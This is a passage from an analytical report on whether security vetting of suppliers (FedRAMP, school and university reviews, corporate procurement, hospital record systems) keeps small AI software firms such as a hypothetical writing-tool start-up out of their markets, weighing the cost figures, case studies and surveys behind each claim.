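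His four suppliers are a poor match for Redpen, however. All four owned their infrastructure and three sold it, while Redpen rents from a cloud host that may already have approval. Coalfire's *Securing Your Cloud Solutions for Government Adoption* (2019) estimates that a supplier in that position can inherit 20% to 30% of the required controls, or more, from its host. But Redpen would be adapting an existing system, and Nextgov's *Cloud approval can cost over $2 million* (2016) reports that companies doing so paid more than those that had built theirs with federal rules in mind.

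Coalfire's range is much lower than Goodrich's total partly because it excludes engineering, which made up about half of that total. The fair comparison is with the remaining $1.1m or so. Coalfire also has a financial interest in a low estimate, because it earns fees from companies that decide to apply.

GAO's widely repeated range, from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, mixes suppliers' costs with those of the agencies that sponsored them. The eight suppliers' costs averaged about $1.55m, but they counted different things, and some of the low totals are probably low because they are incomplete. Four left out staff and contractors, and one total of about $367,000 covered only the assessor. A small business that included labour, contractors, the assessor and changes to its infrastructure reported $3m.

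That $3m is close to the top of the range, as one would expect if the cost depends little on a firm's size, but it is a single case. Three of the eight were small businesses, and GAO published no separate total for them. GAO did not verify the figures and warned against generalising from so small a sample. All 13 suppliers, Virtru and Goodrich's four had obtained approval, so these estimates leave out any company that spent heavily and then gave up.

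FedRAMP costs recur every year. Ackerly said that many companies at first think of FedRAMP as a one-time effort, but that Virtru's annual assessments were not much cheaper than the original one.

Estimates of how long approval takes differ partly because they count from different starting points. Cheriyan told the House in 2019 that approval took five and a half to eight months on average. Coalfire's estimate for the same year was nine to twelve months from the start of the assessment. Virtru, which won approval in March 2019, took 20 months from its official start, even though it was in Washington and employed people who knew how federal agencies work. By late 2024 the wait for FedRAMP's own review was 30 weeks, according to a member of the advisory committee, and it began only after a federal agency had approved the product. FedRAMP later acknowledged that new suppliers at that time expected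 the whole process to take two to three years, if they could find a sponsor.

By Goodrich's figures, Redpen needs about $4.4m a year in federal sales. If it spent two years of its three-year plan waiting, it would need more than $8m in the remaining year.

### A short list that grew in 2025

FedRAMP had approved 143 products by July 2019 and 300 by April 2023. By mid-2024, after about ten years of approvals, the total was still below 350, and the program had averaged fewer than 50 approvals a year over the previous five years, according to a July post by FedRAMP (2025). The White House had by then adopted a policy in which it envisioned many thousands of approved services.

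Officials mostly blamed a lack of staff. Cheriyan said the process was largely manual and demand had outgrown the programme's capacity. Jack Wilmer, a Defense Department official who served on the joint board, told the 2019 hearing that the board had to keep monitoring every service it approved, which limited how many it could take on. The subcommittee's chairman, Gerry Connolly, said he had heard "through the grapevine" that some officials wanted few approved suppliers because a short list was easier to manage. This is hearsay, but if true, it would give those officials a motive to restrict entry even if, contrary to Stigler's theory, no incumbent had asked them to.

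In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, FedRAMP approved 131 services through the older process and 13 through 20x. Much of the rise came from clearing a queue of nearly 90 services that already had sponsors and were waiting when the year began. FedRAMP moved almost its entire staff to clearing the queue. Its board also changed the aim of the final review from eliminating all risk to giving agencies the information they needed to judge risks. The long queue was therefore partly a result of how FedRAMP had chosen to review services.

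Demand also rose. Suppliers had submitted 69 packages by July 2025, more than the previous full-year record of 67. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services* reports that the number of authorized services later reached 500.

### How many approved suppliers were small

FedRAMP (2018) said small businesses made up over 30% of its suppliers. In 2019, Cheriyan said about 33% of approved products came from small businesses. But in March 2023 the acting director, Brian Conrad, said only around 10% of almost 300 approved companies were small. If the 2019 and 2023 figures are both right, the small-business count fell from about 47 to about 30 while the whole list doubled.

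The counts may not be comparable, since one is of products and the other of companies, but Conrad's "almost 300" is so close to GAO's count of 300 services a month later that he was probably counting services too. Some firms may have outgrown the definition of "small" or been bought by larger ones, and the officials may have used different definitions. Without a list of the firms behind each percentage, it is impossible to tell whether small suppliers were dropping out or the counting had changed.

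The definition of "small" is also broad. The 2018 post cited a limit of $35.5m in sales and about 1,500 employees, which is 125 times Redpen's staff. Virtru had more than 120 employees when Ackerly testified.

Coalfire's 2017 report found that more than 40% of approved suppliers had revenue below $100m in 2016, and 14% had less than $10m. The second figure is more informative about start-ups, because a $2.25m approval would cost a firm of that size more than a fifth of its annual revenue.

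The number of approved suppliers is a poor guide to where agencies spend their money. Just over half of the approved suppliers in 2017 served only one or two agencies. Coalfire's 2019 edition describes a few large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that held approvals covering many services. An agency could therefore buy a new feature from one of these companies under an existing approval, while a newcomer offering the same feature had to start the approval process from the beginning.

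The number of rivals each approved product faced is even harder to determine. Coalfire wrote in 2017 that "competitive depth is shallow", which it presented to clients as an opportunity, but it gave no number of suppliers per category. GAO sorted approvals by impact level and by whether the service was infrastructure, a platform or finished software. Neither breakdown shows how many approved writing tools an agency can choose from, and a list of 300 services could include twenty rivals for one task and a single supplier for another.

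### A filter on capital or a level field

In *FedRAMP Is filtering out innovation, not just risk* (June 2026), Denisenko argues that FedRAMP filters companies by capital as well as by security, because a start-up must pay for up to 18 months of compliance work before it earns anything from an agency. She writes that most such companies walk away, but does not say how many have done so. Denisenko runs Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP services. Connolly went further in 2019, saying that no small business could afford to risk millions of dollars with no guarantee of when approval would come.

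The evidence supports a milder version of Connolly's claim, which is too strong because Virtru took that risk and some companies with under $10m in revenue also obtained approval. Ackerly called the $1.6m a significant share of Virtru's annual revenue and thought the decision would be high-risk for many small companies. He is credible on this point because he otherwise praised the programme and said it had improved Virtru's security for all its customers.

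FedRAMP argued the opposite in its 2018 post. After talking with more than 40 small businesses, it reported that approval "levels the playing field" because some agencies require it in competitive purchases. This fits Akerlof's account of how a certificate can stand in for a well-known name. But this requirement helps Redpen only after it has been approved, and all of the small businesses FedRAMP consulted were already prepared for the process, going through it or done with it. FedRAMP also conceded that approval takes a larger share of a small company's resources.

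The stronger argument for FedRAMP is that a supplier pays for one approval and can use it at every agency. At the 2019 hearing, Wilmer said that agencies had reused the joint board's approvals 722 times and avoided $180m in costs, or about $250,000 per reuse. Cheriyan told the hearing that the whole programme had avoided $285m, with an average of eight reuses for each of 143 products. That also comes to about $250,000 per reuse, so officials had probably assumed a standard saving for each reuse rather than measured it.

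At a saving of $250,000 per review, an approval would have to replace four or five separate agency reviews to cover the roughly $1.1m that Goodrich's suppliers spent on the process itself. The average product was reused far more often than that, but the average included some products with more than 150 reuses. The half of suppliers that served only one or two agencies in 2017 fell short. The calculation also overstates the suppliers' savings, because part of the $250,000 was saved by the agencies.

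Agencies were also inconsistent about reusing each other's reviews. Wilmer said that 120 of about 140 approvals had needed no further work by the Defense Department. But in Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage*, Dave McClure of Coalfire described officials who refused to accept any other agency's review. Virtru had to adjust its approach for each agency.

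On this evidence, a reusable approval was worth most to suppliers with many federal customers. It could also work well for a company of Virtru's size if other agencies followed the first. The critics' view fits a firm like Redpen better, because the fees and the wait would have used up its money before reuse could help. Neither view shows how many firms would have sold to agencies under a cheaper process, since some that stayed away may have had insecure products or nothing agencies wanted.

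### Time and cost by size of firm

In 2019 Ackerly urged FedRAMP to publish figures that would have tested these claims properly, namely the average time that companies of different sizes took to reach each milestone. In June 2020 ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, asked Congress to require data on approval times by size and complexity of supplier, to make sure that FedRAMP was not a barrier to competition. Such data would show whether small suppliers waited longer, but would miss those that never applied.

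Four years later, ExecutiveGov (2024) reported in July that FedRAMP was asking suppliers and assessors which measures of its performance mattered most. That month, the White House budget office told agencies to report what they spent on sponsorship, and GAO accepted this as fulfilling one of its recommendations. The order does not cover suppliers' costs.

One member of the advisory committee noted in its 2024 draft that there was little information on the actual barriers to entry and no detail on costs or time. The draft nevertheless proposed cutting small businesses' average approval time by 30% and their costs by at least 25%, without giving a starting figure for either.

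## Schools and universities: separate reviews by many buyers

A supplier with federal approval could use it at more than one agency, but education has no equivalent approval. *Uncovering Privacy and Security Challenges In K-12 Schools* (Chanenson, Sloane and colleagues, 2023) uses a federal database that lists 13,244 public school districts. Each district can make its own decisions about software, and so can each university. At $10,000 a review, the $5m that Redpen would spend on federal approval would pay for reviews in fewer than 4% of those districts.

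Legal requirements also vary by state. Two federal laws apply nationwide. FERPA governs when a school may disclose a student's records, and COPPA gives parents control over data that online services collect from children under 13. At least 40 states have added their own laws affecting student data, and these differ widely. Redpen may satisfy a district in one state and still need a new contract to sell in another.

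### What universities check, and when

Kelso and colleagues sent 51 invitations and held their interviews between August 2023 and April 2024. Nine of the 13 university leaders said they look for features, robustness and reliability in teaching software, and nine named budget. The interviewers varied their follow-up questions, so the true counts could be higher. Security usually came up later in the process. One leader said it felt like an afterthought for suppliers too, because they always emphasized sales.

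This late timing weakens the argument that certificates help unknown firms. Akerlof's careful seller gains from a certificate if buyers look at it while choosing. A university that chooses on features and price, and only then sends the winner to its security office, can reject a careless supplier but doesn't reward one for being more careful than its rivals. Redpen's spending on security may help it pass the review without helping it get chosen.

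Several leaders also doubted that they learn much from the 300-question HECVAT. Some suppliers answer ambiguously, and a leader at one university said that if a supplier lies, "you have no way to detect" it. New York City's schools may have had a dishonest supplier in Illuminate Education, whose grading platform lost data on about 820,000 current and former students in 2022. City officials quoted by Chalkbeat, an education news site, said the company had promised to encrypt all student data but had not done so.

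One leader instead looks at how much effort a supplier put into the form. The leader thinks a supplier that gives two-word answers probably isn't serious, and finds detailed answers somewhat reassuring. This is a sensible way to use a weak test, but the result partly depends on whether a company can afford someone to write good answers. The same leader preferred to see a SOC 2 report and a penetration test, in which a hired expert tries to break into the system. Both are harder to fake and cost the supplier more.

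Universities don't have enough staff to check what they receive. All seven universities in the study were struggling to keep up with the growing number of audits. Two leaders responded by using fewer products and favouring systems that combine several functions. This gives incumbents an advantage regardless of what the review costs the supplier. A university that already runs a large learning platform can avoid a review by using the platform's own writing tool, even if Redpen has a perfect HECVAT ready.

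Five leaders also consult colleagues at other universities before they buy, which can help them avoid a bad supplier. But colleagues can't vouch for a supplier that none of them has used, so Redpen's first few campuses will be the hardest to win.

Once a university signs with a supplier, it usually keeps that supplier for the length of the contract, which the leaders put at three to five years. Universities rarely audit a supplier again before renewal, and ending the relationship is slow. One leader thought that perhaps only half of departures end with the supplier confirming that it has deleted the data. Schools have the same difficulty. EdSurge's *Breaking Up With Edtech Is Hard to Do* (2025) reports that the Beaverton district in Oregon had retired 59 tools since February 2025. Retiring each one took 72 days on average, although the district's contracts allow 60.

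### Why large suppliers can refuse

Redpen will answer all 300 questions because a $15,000 contract matters to it. A company that earns most of its money outside education has much less reason to do so. One leader told Kelso and colleagues that big companies are "probably not going to fill one out for us". Another said suppliers had refused to remove a contract term, so the university had to accept the risk or do without the software.

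A large firm can therefore skip a review that a small firm has to complete. It's unclear how often this happens, because the interviews don't show how many universities still bought from a supplier that had refused. A large supplier may also have a SOC 2 report that covers many of the same questions. But even some of the country's largest public universities said they had little power over suppliers.

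Universities have more influence over suppliers when they act together. One leader said the only way to get the major companies to act was for higher education as a whole to demand a response. Another described a supplier that stopped using student data after universities across the sector raised concerns. This is only one unnamed supplier, but the concession matters a great deal for AI products because student essays are useful training material.

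According to one leader, suppliers try to prevent this by deliberately keeping universities apart, offering each one "exclusive" terms, and writing contracts that forbid it from showing those terms to others. Universities also have different needs. A leader at a university with a large medical and research operation said its needs differed too much from those of its peers for collaboration to be easy. Smaller universities and community colleges often don't belong to the coalitions.

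### School districts

School districts have even less bargaining power. Chanenson and colleagues interviewed 18 officials and technology staff from 11 districts in nine states in the second half of 2021. They recruited many interviewees through partner organisations and education-technology conferences, so the group was probably more alert to privacy than most.

Sixteen of the 18 said they considered privacy when they chose software, but few could explain how. One official relied on the supplier's reputation and did not evaluate privacy or security. Seven asked neighbouring districts for their opinions. Both habits take little effort and are reasonable for an office with few staff, and they help suppliers that other districts already know.

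Ten people discussed whether a district can change a supplier's contract. They said companies rarely write special terms for schools because schools don't buy enough. Only two, both from affluent districts, mentioned negotiating better protection for student data. The others could mostly accept the terms or go elsewhere. One district went elsewhere when a maths programme asked for students' social security numbers and whether they received free or reduced-price lunches. Turning down the company that runs every student's email would be harder.

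A state law can give a district power it doesn't have as a customer. In the spring of 2020, a Connecticut official considered Zoom far better than other video services, but her district couldn't use it that semester because Zoom had not yet pledged to comply with the state's student-privacy law. The law kept schools from using a product with well-known security problems, and they didn't have to investigate those problems themselves. It also left them with what she thought was a worse product when they most needed a good one. Zoom was growing very quickly at the time, so the law was not shutting out an obscure newcomer.

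### Chicago and the rest of Illinois

Illinois offers the clearest comparison because its districts applied the same law in two different ways. According to Jacobson's *Ready or Not*, the governor signed amendments to the Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) in August 2019, and they took effect on July 1, 2021. A district now needs a written agreement with any company that receives its students' data through a service covered by the law.

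Most Illinois school districts used a standard agreement. Chicago, the largest district, decided the standard text wasn't protective enough and added its own conditions. Craig Youngberg, its director of information security, said the district wanted to send out as little data as possible, so that little would leak when a breach came. A 2018 breach at Pearson, a testing company, had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of current and former Chicago students.

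That autumn, many Chicago teachers could no longer use their usual software. Axios' *CPS policy blocks student access to computer software* (2021) reports that students in the suburb of Wilmette could use programs that Chicago students couldn't. Student newspapers in Chicago lost publishing software that 194 other schools in the state still had. SOPPA applied to all of these schools, so Chicago's extra conditions, and the time its office took to apply them, must explain most of the difference.

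Chicago may also have applied the law too broadly. The amendments cover services "designed and primarily used" for school purposes, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Doing Your Homework on Updated Illinois Student Privacy Compliance* (2021). Adobe sells its design programs mainly to adults. WBBM Newsradio's *CPS blocks access to educational software programs to protect student privacy* reports that Cassie Creswell, a parent advocate who helped write the law, said it shouldn't apply to general software like this. The district kept its policy, which covers both free and paid tools.

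The district kept using Aspen, its grading system, although Aspen was not on the approved list either. Students asked why, and officials did not answer Axios' questions about it. A district can block a coding website more easily than it can stop using the system that records its grades.

### New York's agreements

New York's Education Law 2-d similarly requires each supplier to sign an agreement on how it handles student information, explain what data it collects and how it protects that data, and meet recognised security standards. Bay Shore School District, on Long Island, tells staff they can't use a product, including free websites and browser extensions, if the supplier won't sign.

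New York City enforced its review process loosely until two suppliers suffered breaches. In 2023 it added steps, and suppliers then had to sign a data privacy agreement, complete security questionnaires and pass a review by the city's technology office. Chalkbeat reported that this could take months and that scores of products were still waiting when the school year began. The city also disabled the "Sign in with Google" button on products it had not approved, so an entrant needed the city's approval before students could log in with accounts run by Google, one of the entrant's largest potential competitors.

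In July 2026 New York City's schools chancellor asked principals to stop buying software until the city had finished its guidance on AI. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reports that many schools must place a new order each year for programs they already use, so the pause could interrupt those too. The chancellor exempted software for legally required services and for opening schools, so suppliers of essential systems were the least likely to be affected, as with Aspen in Chicago.

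### Whether small suppliers lost most

*Overkill* (Wilson, 2021), an article in the student newspaper of Lane Tech, a Chicago high school, gives the most detail on individual suppliers. The newspaper was not neutral, because it had lost its own layout software, but Wilson interviewed the district's security director as well as angry teachers. Dey's report in the *Chicago Sun-Times* also lists blocked products. The table also includes New York's best-known delay.

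| Product | Supplier | Place and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Adobe, a very large company | Chicago, 2021 | Students lost access while talks continued |
| Code.org | National non-profit | Chicago, 2021 | Rejected the district's terms, according to a teacher |
| Scratch | Non-profit foundation | Chicago, 2021 | District barred it, after co-hosting coding nights with the foundation |
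| Kahoot! and Desmos | Widely used education products | Chicago, 2021 | Not approved in September |
| Software for a logic-design course | University project | Chicago, 2021 | Developers never answered the teacher |
| ClassDojo | Widely used classroom app | New York City, 2023 | Still under review as the school year began |

Large and established suppliers lost access as well as small firms. Adobe is many thousands of times the size of Redpen, and ClassDojo and Kahoot! were incumbents in classrooms. Code.org had agreements with other Illinois districts and turned down only Chicago's version. All of these suppliers had lawyers, and they lost access because they and the district had not agreed on terms.

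Non-profits are prominent on the list, perhaps because each buyer does its own review. A supplier that gives its product away earns nothing from an additional school, so any review costs it more than it earns. The logic-design program needed an agreement because it collected a first name and an email address. Its developers, probably a professor and some graduate students, had no legal team and no reason to find one for a single high-school class. Youngberg conceded that the district would have to look again at small non-profits, but he didn't want a lower standard for them, since a breach of 20,000 student records does the same harm no matter who held them.

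A small company that charges for its product has more reason to persist, but it can run out of money while it waits. An assistant principal at Lane Tech said a single official handled the city's backlog. Doug Levin, who runs a national group that tracks cyberattacks on schools, told Chalkbeat that New York's process could be costly and a "very heavy lift" for smaller companies, but ClassDojo said it expected no difficulty.

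No one seems to have counted approvals and refusals by size of supplier in either state. The cases suggest that extra local conditions kept out both large and small suppliers at first, and that the large ones were better able to wait. This is a narrower conclusion than critics of vetting usually draw.

### Agreements that other districts can join

Much of this work is repetitive, and districts share it through a standard agreement. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of state alliances, publishes the agreement in versions for different states. Once one district signs it with a supplier, the supplier can offer the same terms to other districts in the state, which join by adding their signatures.

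For Redpen, this turns hundreds of negotiations into one. The Illinois alliance had 791 member districts in 2021, so a supplier that signed once could in principle reach all of them without renegotiating who owns the essays. This works only if districts leave most of the text unchanged, because a second district can't simply join an agreement that the first one has rewritten. Chicago's refusal was damaging because it took the largest customer in the state out of the common system.

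The people Chanenson and colleagues interviewed mostly disliked standard contracts written by suppliers. Members of privacy alliances, however, liked their shared contracts, because a signature showed that the supplier met a known standard. Six of the 11 districts belonged to an alliance or similar group, and the researchers found their staff generally better informed, though alliance members may have been more interested in privacy to begin with.

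New York has regional bodies that buy services for several school districts at once. One of them, Erie 1 BOCES, signed a *Master License and Service Agreement* with the software company ExploreLearning on behalf of every participating region. Small suppliers can manage this kind of paperwork. CABOCES's *Vendor Agreements*, from a rural region in the west of the state, lists Little Bee Speech and Home Speech Home alongside Khan Academy and IXL.

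Much duplication remains. Agreements on that list expire on different dates and need renewing. Avon Central School District, a small district in the same part of New York, still signed its own contract with 99math, a maths-game company, the *Data Sharing and Confidentiality Agreement* (2024). The contract attaches the district's own bill of rights for data privacy, which every New York district must have. A shared agreement also settles only the contract, so each district may still send a questionnaire, check how the product connects to its records and decide whether its teachers want it. Neither state has published figures on how many hours or dollars the shared agreements save.

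### AllHere and the case for longevity

Some of the university leaders whom Kelso and colleagues interviewed weighed a supplier's longevity, and events in Los Angeles show why a buyer might.

In 2023 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the country's second largest, hired the start-up AllHere to build a chatbot for students and parents under a contract worth up to $6m. The district launched the chatbot, named Ed, at a high school in March 2024. About three months later AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district, which had paid about $3m, took the chatbot offline. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that year. Federal prosecutors then charged its founder with defrauding investors by overstating the company's revenue and customers.

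Nobody would have predicted this from a security questionnaire. A supplier can encrypt every record and still be unable to pay its engineers, and a SOC 2 report doesn't audit its finances. When a supplier fails, the school loses the product and must find out who now holds its students' data. If Redpen had only a few months of cash left, a university would be right to hesitate, however good Redpen's tutor was.

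But a rule based on age would not have helped Los Angeles, because AllHere, founded in 2016, was about seven years old when it won the contract. Checking its accounts might have helped, although prosecutors allege that the company had already misled investors who asked about its finances. The district had also commissioned a custom product, so no other supplier could take over when AllHere failed. The case is a good reason to ask a small supplier about its cash and its other customers and to plan for its failure, but a much weaker reason to prefer the oldest or largest company.

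### Which AI products got in

OpenAI, a newcomer to education, made the largest university sale of 2025. In February, California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It agreed to pay about $17m for 18 months, or less than $2 a month per person, compared with $20 a month for an individual subscription. The low price and ChatGPT's fame probably explain the sale. An existing customer relationship can't, since OpenAI had no office software on campus to build on. Price also mattered to the nine university leaders who named budget as a priority.

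By 2025, Google and Microsoft were instead offering AI assistants through the education accounts that schools and universities already used for email and documents, with a basic version at no extra charge. Miami-Dade, the third-largest school district, gave more than 100,000 high-school students access to Google's Gemini that year. Such a district has already signed Google's contract, trained its teachers and created the students' accounts, so it can skip much of the work that Redpen would require and does not have to find money in its budget.

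Google started from a very strong position in schools. When Chanenson and colleagues scanned 15,573 school and district web domains, about 70% linked to google.com, more than to any other outside site. A link doesn't prove that a school uses Google's classroom products, and many of these links probably led to maps or shared documents. Still, only about a fifth of the domains linked to each of the leading education-specific sites, Zoom and Scholastic.

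Google's free assistant comes with a district's existing account, so the effects of price and existing accounts are hard to separate. Vetting is part of the same advantage, because a district that has already approved Google's terms has less to review when it considers the assistant. Nobody has compared districts that differ in only one of these respects, so it is unknown how much of Google's success comes from vetting.

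In 2026 the two largest districts decided whether children should use generative AI at all, a question that a review of data security doesn't address. *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that on September 2 New York City announced that students up to eighth grade could not use generative AI in school. The rule affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the total. Los Angeles had just gone further, and its software now blocks every generative AI tool on students' laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). Such rules shut out even a supplier with a perfect privacy record.

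New York made a small exception for high schools and approved five pilots. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists them as Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools. Each product had to pass the city's privacy and security review, and the city also looked for tools that make students do their own thinking in writing or maths. Four of the five come from small, specialised education suppliers, and none comes from Google or Microsoft.

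Small suppliers passed one of the most demanding reviews in American education, and the city then chose them for what their products do in a classroom. This is evidence that strict vetting does not always leave schools with the largest providers. The suppliers' access is limited, however. Quill's students will use it for about 15 minutes a week, and each student may take part in only one pilot. A writing tutor like Redpen that missed this round cannot reach New York's students as a general classroom tool this year, even if it protects data better than Quill does.

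School districts find it harder to refuse AI from a supplier they already depend on. In November 2026, Google said schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Two months earlier, the district had been able to block every chatbot in a single day.

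## Why companies buy AI from suppliers they already use

A private company sets most of its own vetting rules, so it can drop checks that aren't worthwhile. Many companies still prefer suppliers they already use. Vetting explains some of that preference, but much of it would remain without vetting.

### What an existing supplier has that Redpen lacks

Redpen's third buyer, the insurance company with 20,000 employees, wants a writing assistant for the 500 people who write to customers about claims. Suppose it already pays for a Microsoft package of email, document storage and office software that includes a writing assistant. The insurer can switch that assistant on or buy Redpen.

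Microsoft has already passed the insurer's security review. The security team may look at the new feature, but it doesn't need to ask again who audits Microsoft's data centres, while Redpen has to answer every question. This part of Microsoft's advantage comes entirely from vetting, and its size depends on how the insurer treats new features. Supply Chain Dive reports that the software review site G2 surveyed 1,169 business decision-makers and found that most of their companies had set stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology. Such rules widen the gap if the insurer applies them only to new purchases, but if they also cover features from existing suppliers, Microsoft must repeat part of the review.

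The signed contract and data agreement also save time. The contract settles liability, payment and termination, often including for products the insurer adds later. Both agreements may already cover a new AI feature, although the lawyers should reopen the data agreement if Microsoft wants to use the documents for something new, such as training a model. Only the data agreement counts as vetting, because the insurer would have to negotiate price and liability with Redpen even if it cared nothing about privacy.

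Microsoft's assistant can open the claims letters because they are already in Microsoft's storage. Redpen needs a connection to that storage, which someone has to build and then repair whenever either side changes its software. This is mostly engineering work, though vetting adds to it because each connection opens another route to the insurer's data. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports on a survey of 123 senior managers by the venture firm Operator Collective. The managers' most common request was for a single view across all their existing data sources. This demand could favour an outside firm, since Microsoft has little reason to make its assistant work well with competitors' systems.

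Bundled pricing can lead a company to pass over a better product, regardless of vetting. Suppose Redpen is worth $400 per user per year to the insurer and costs $360, while Microsoft's assistant is worth $250 and adds nothing to the bill. The insurer gains $40 per user from Redpen and $250 from Microsoft's assistant. Redpen would have to charge less than $150 to win the sale, but it spends $216 a year serving each user, given its 40% margin on the $360 price.

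Managers also have careers to protect. If Microsoft's assistant writes a bad letter, the manager who chose it can say that thousands of others chose it too. If Redpen goes bankrupt, that manager must explain why the insurer relied on a firm of twelve people. Wachter, in *Damn it, they're good*, recalls the motto of corporate technology departments in the 1980s that "Nobody ever lost their job going with IBM." Vetting probably helps Redpen here, because the manager can defend the choice by citing a passed review and a genuine SOC 2 report. Abolishing vetting could therefore increase this part of the incumbent's advantage. However, a security review cannot guarantee that Redpen will exist in five years, as Los Angeles learned with AllHere.

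Finally, someone has to find and try Redpen. A third of the managers in Yen's survey said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools, and 69% of the tools they mentioned came up only once. Regardless of what the security team requires, a manager facing hundreds of similar products can save weeks by looking only at what existing suppliers offer.

### The Andreessen Horowitz survey

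The survey that Andreessen Horowitz published in January 2026 measures the preference for incumbents, but it can't show how much each cause contributes to it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives, all vice-presidents or above at companies on the Global 2000 list of the world's largest public companies. Every company had revenue of at least $500m, and 88% had more than $1bn.

The executives, 65% of whom preferred incumbents, were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 74%. Wang and colleagues give no separate figures for the three reasons cited: trust, integration and simpler procurement. Trust might come from a passed security review or from ten years of reliable email service. Simpler procurement might mean avoiding a 300-question form or having one fewer invoice to process. Vetting could therefore explain most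 of the preference or very little of it.

The same executives were willing to use newer suppliers. Most of their companies used several model families, and 44% had Anthropic's models in production, or 63% including trials. The share of executives comfortable with a developer hosting its models for them directly, rather than using a cloud host or another route, rose from about 40% in March 2024 to about 80% by January 2026.

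These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can prefer Microsoft's office assistant and still give its programmers Anthropic's models. Companies may also prefer Microsoft partly because they haven't tried alternatives. In an earlier survey by the same investment firm, software developers who tried Cursor, a start-up's coding tool, then rated Microsoft's Copilot 48 points lower on a scale from -100 to 100. G2 found that nearly half of buyers at large companies had changed software providers to get better AI features, though some may have moved to a larger provider.

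### What companies pay for

Payment records show what companies bought, which may differ from what executives say they prefer. The payments company Ramp publishes an index of its customers' AI purchases, and it has less of a stake in the results than an investor in OpenAI. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp counts a business as an adopter in a given month if it paid for an AI product or service that month.

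In October 2026, 44.8% of those businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Another 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, up from 4.1% a month earlier. OpenAI's early start in business chatbots evidently did not keep it ahead of Anthropic among these customers, and a third developer could still increase its share by half in a month.

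The index is weaker evidence about incumbents such as Microsoft. It misses AI included in an existing subscription at no extra charge, and if a company uses Anthropic's models through Amazon, the index probably records the payment as going to Amazon. Nearly all of the 85,000 businesses must also be smaller than the companies Wang and colleagues surveyed, and many probably do little vetting. The number of customers is also a poor measure of sales, because 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that Kharazian tracks for OpenAI and Anthropic. All three developers can afford as many security reviews as their customers want, so they are poor proxies for Redpen.

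### New models through an old cloud contract

A company can use a new developer's model without taking on the developer as a supplier. Suppose an insurer keeps its claims system on Amazon's cloud and wants to try Anthropic's models. Amazon offers them through Bedrock, a service that gives its cloud customers access to models from several developers.

1. An administrator at the insurer enables the model in the company's existing Amazon account, and may have to accept some extra terms from Anthropic.
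2. The claims system sends text to Amazon, which runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer.
3. Amazon adds the usage to the insurer's monthly bill.

The model has inherited approval, meaning that it benefits from the buyer's earlier vetting of another system. The insurer's security team has already examined how Amazon encrypts data and controls access to it, and those findings apply to text that stays inside Amazon's systems, but not if Amazon only handles the billing and the developer runs the model elsewhere. The findings also don't cover whether the model will misstate a customer's policy.

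By selling through a host, a developer can replace many separate reviews with one arrangement, but it gives up some revenue. Suppose the host keeps 20% of what each customer pays (an invented figure) and a direct sale would require a $10,000 review. On a contract worth $15,000 a year, the host's share is $3,000 a year, so selling through the host is cheaper for more than three years. On a contract worth $1m a year, the share is $200,000, so a developer that sells directly recovers the cost of the review in less than three weeks. A new developer with small contracts should therefore want the host's help, while a famous one with large contracts should want to sell directly, unless the host also brings it customers it couldn't reach alone.

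The host rents out the computers that run the model and earns money even when the insurer prefers a competitor's model to the host's own. It also keeps the insurer's data and software on its cloud and decides which developers to offer. Inherited approval makes it easier for companies to switch between model developers, but it gives them another reason to stay with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Companies could have reached Anthropic's models through a host they already used, so some of its 44% may reflect loyalty to an existing supplier.

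Wang and colleagues don't say how many companies use OpenAI's models through a cloud host. Their 78% figure for OpenAI combines those companies with the ones that use its models directly. Executives have become more comfortable with direct hosting, which suggests that a cloud host's approval now matters less for the leading developers. An unknown developer probably still needs that approval, because the executives were describing growing trust in firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

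Redpen gets less from this arrangement because it sells an application. It could let customers pay through Amazon, but the drafts would still go to Redpen's own software, so the insurer would still have to vet Redpen. Redpen could shorten the review a little by accessing its model through the cloud host that stores its drafts, which would give the insurer one fewer company to check.

### Hospitals and their record suppliers

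Most of a hospital's work runs through one product, the electronic health record, where staff read charts, write notes and order tests. The company that supplies the record already has a contract with the hospital, its security approval and its patients' data. Epic is the largest supplier, with 43.7% of the US market for acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*.

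Two studies of the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey show where hospitals get their AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses answers from 2,174 hospitals in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. Predictive AI estimates risks, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and generative AI writes text, such as visit notes. The percentages below are shares of the hospitals that used each kind of AI, and a hospital could name several sources.

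| Source of the AI | Predictive, 2024 | Predictive, 2025 | Generative, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record supplier | 78% | 74% | 61% |
| Another outside supplier | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 48% | 55% | 29% |

Most hospitals used AI from their record supplier, but they also used AI from other suppliers. By 2025, other suppliers' predictive AI had become almost as widely used as the record suppliers', and their generative AI was much more widely used. Richwine and colleagues suggest that many generative tools depend less on the structured data in the record, so an outside firm needs less cooperation from the record supplier.

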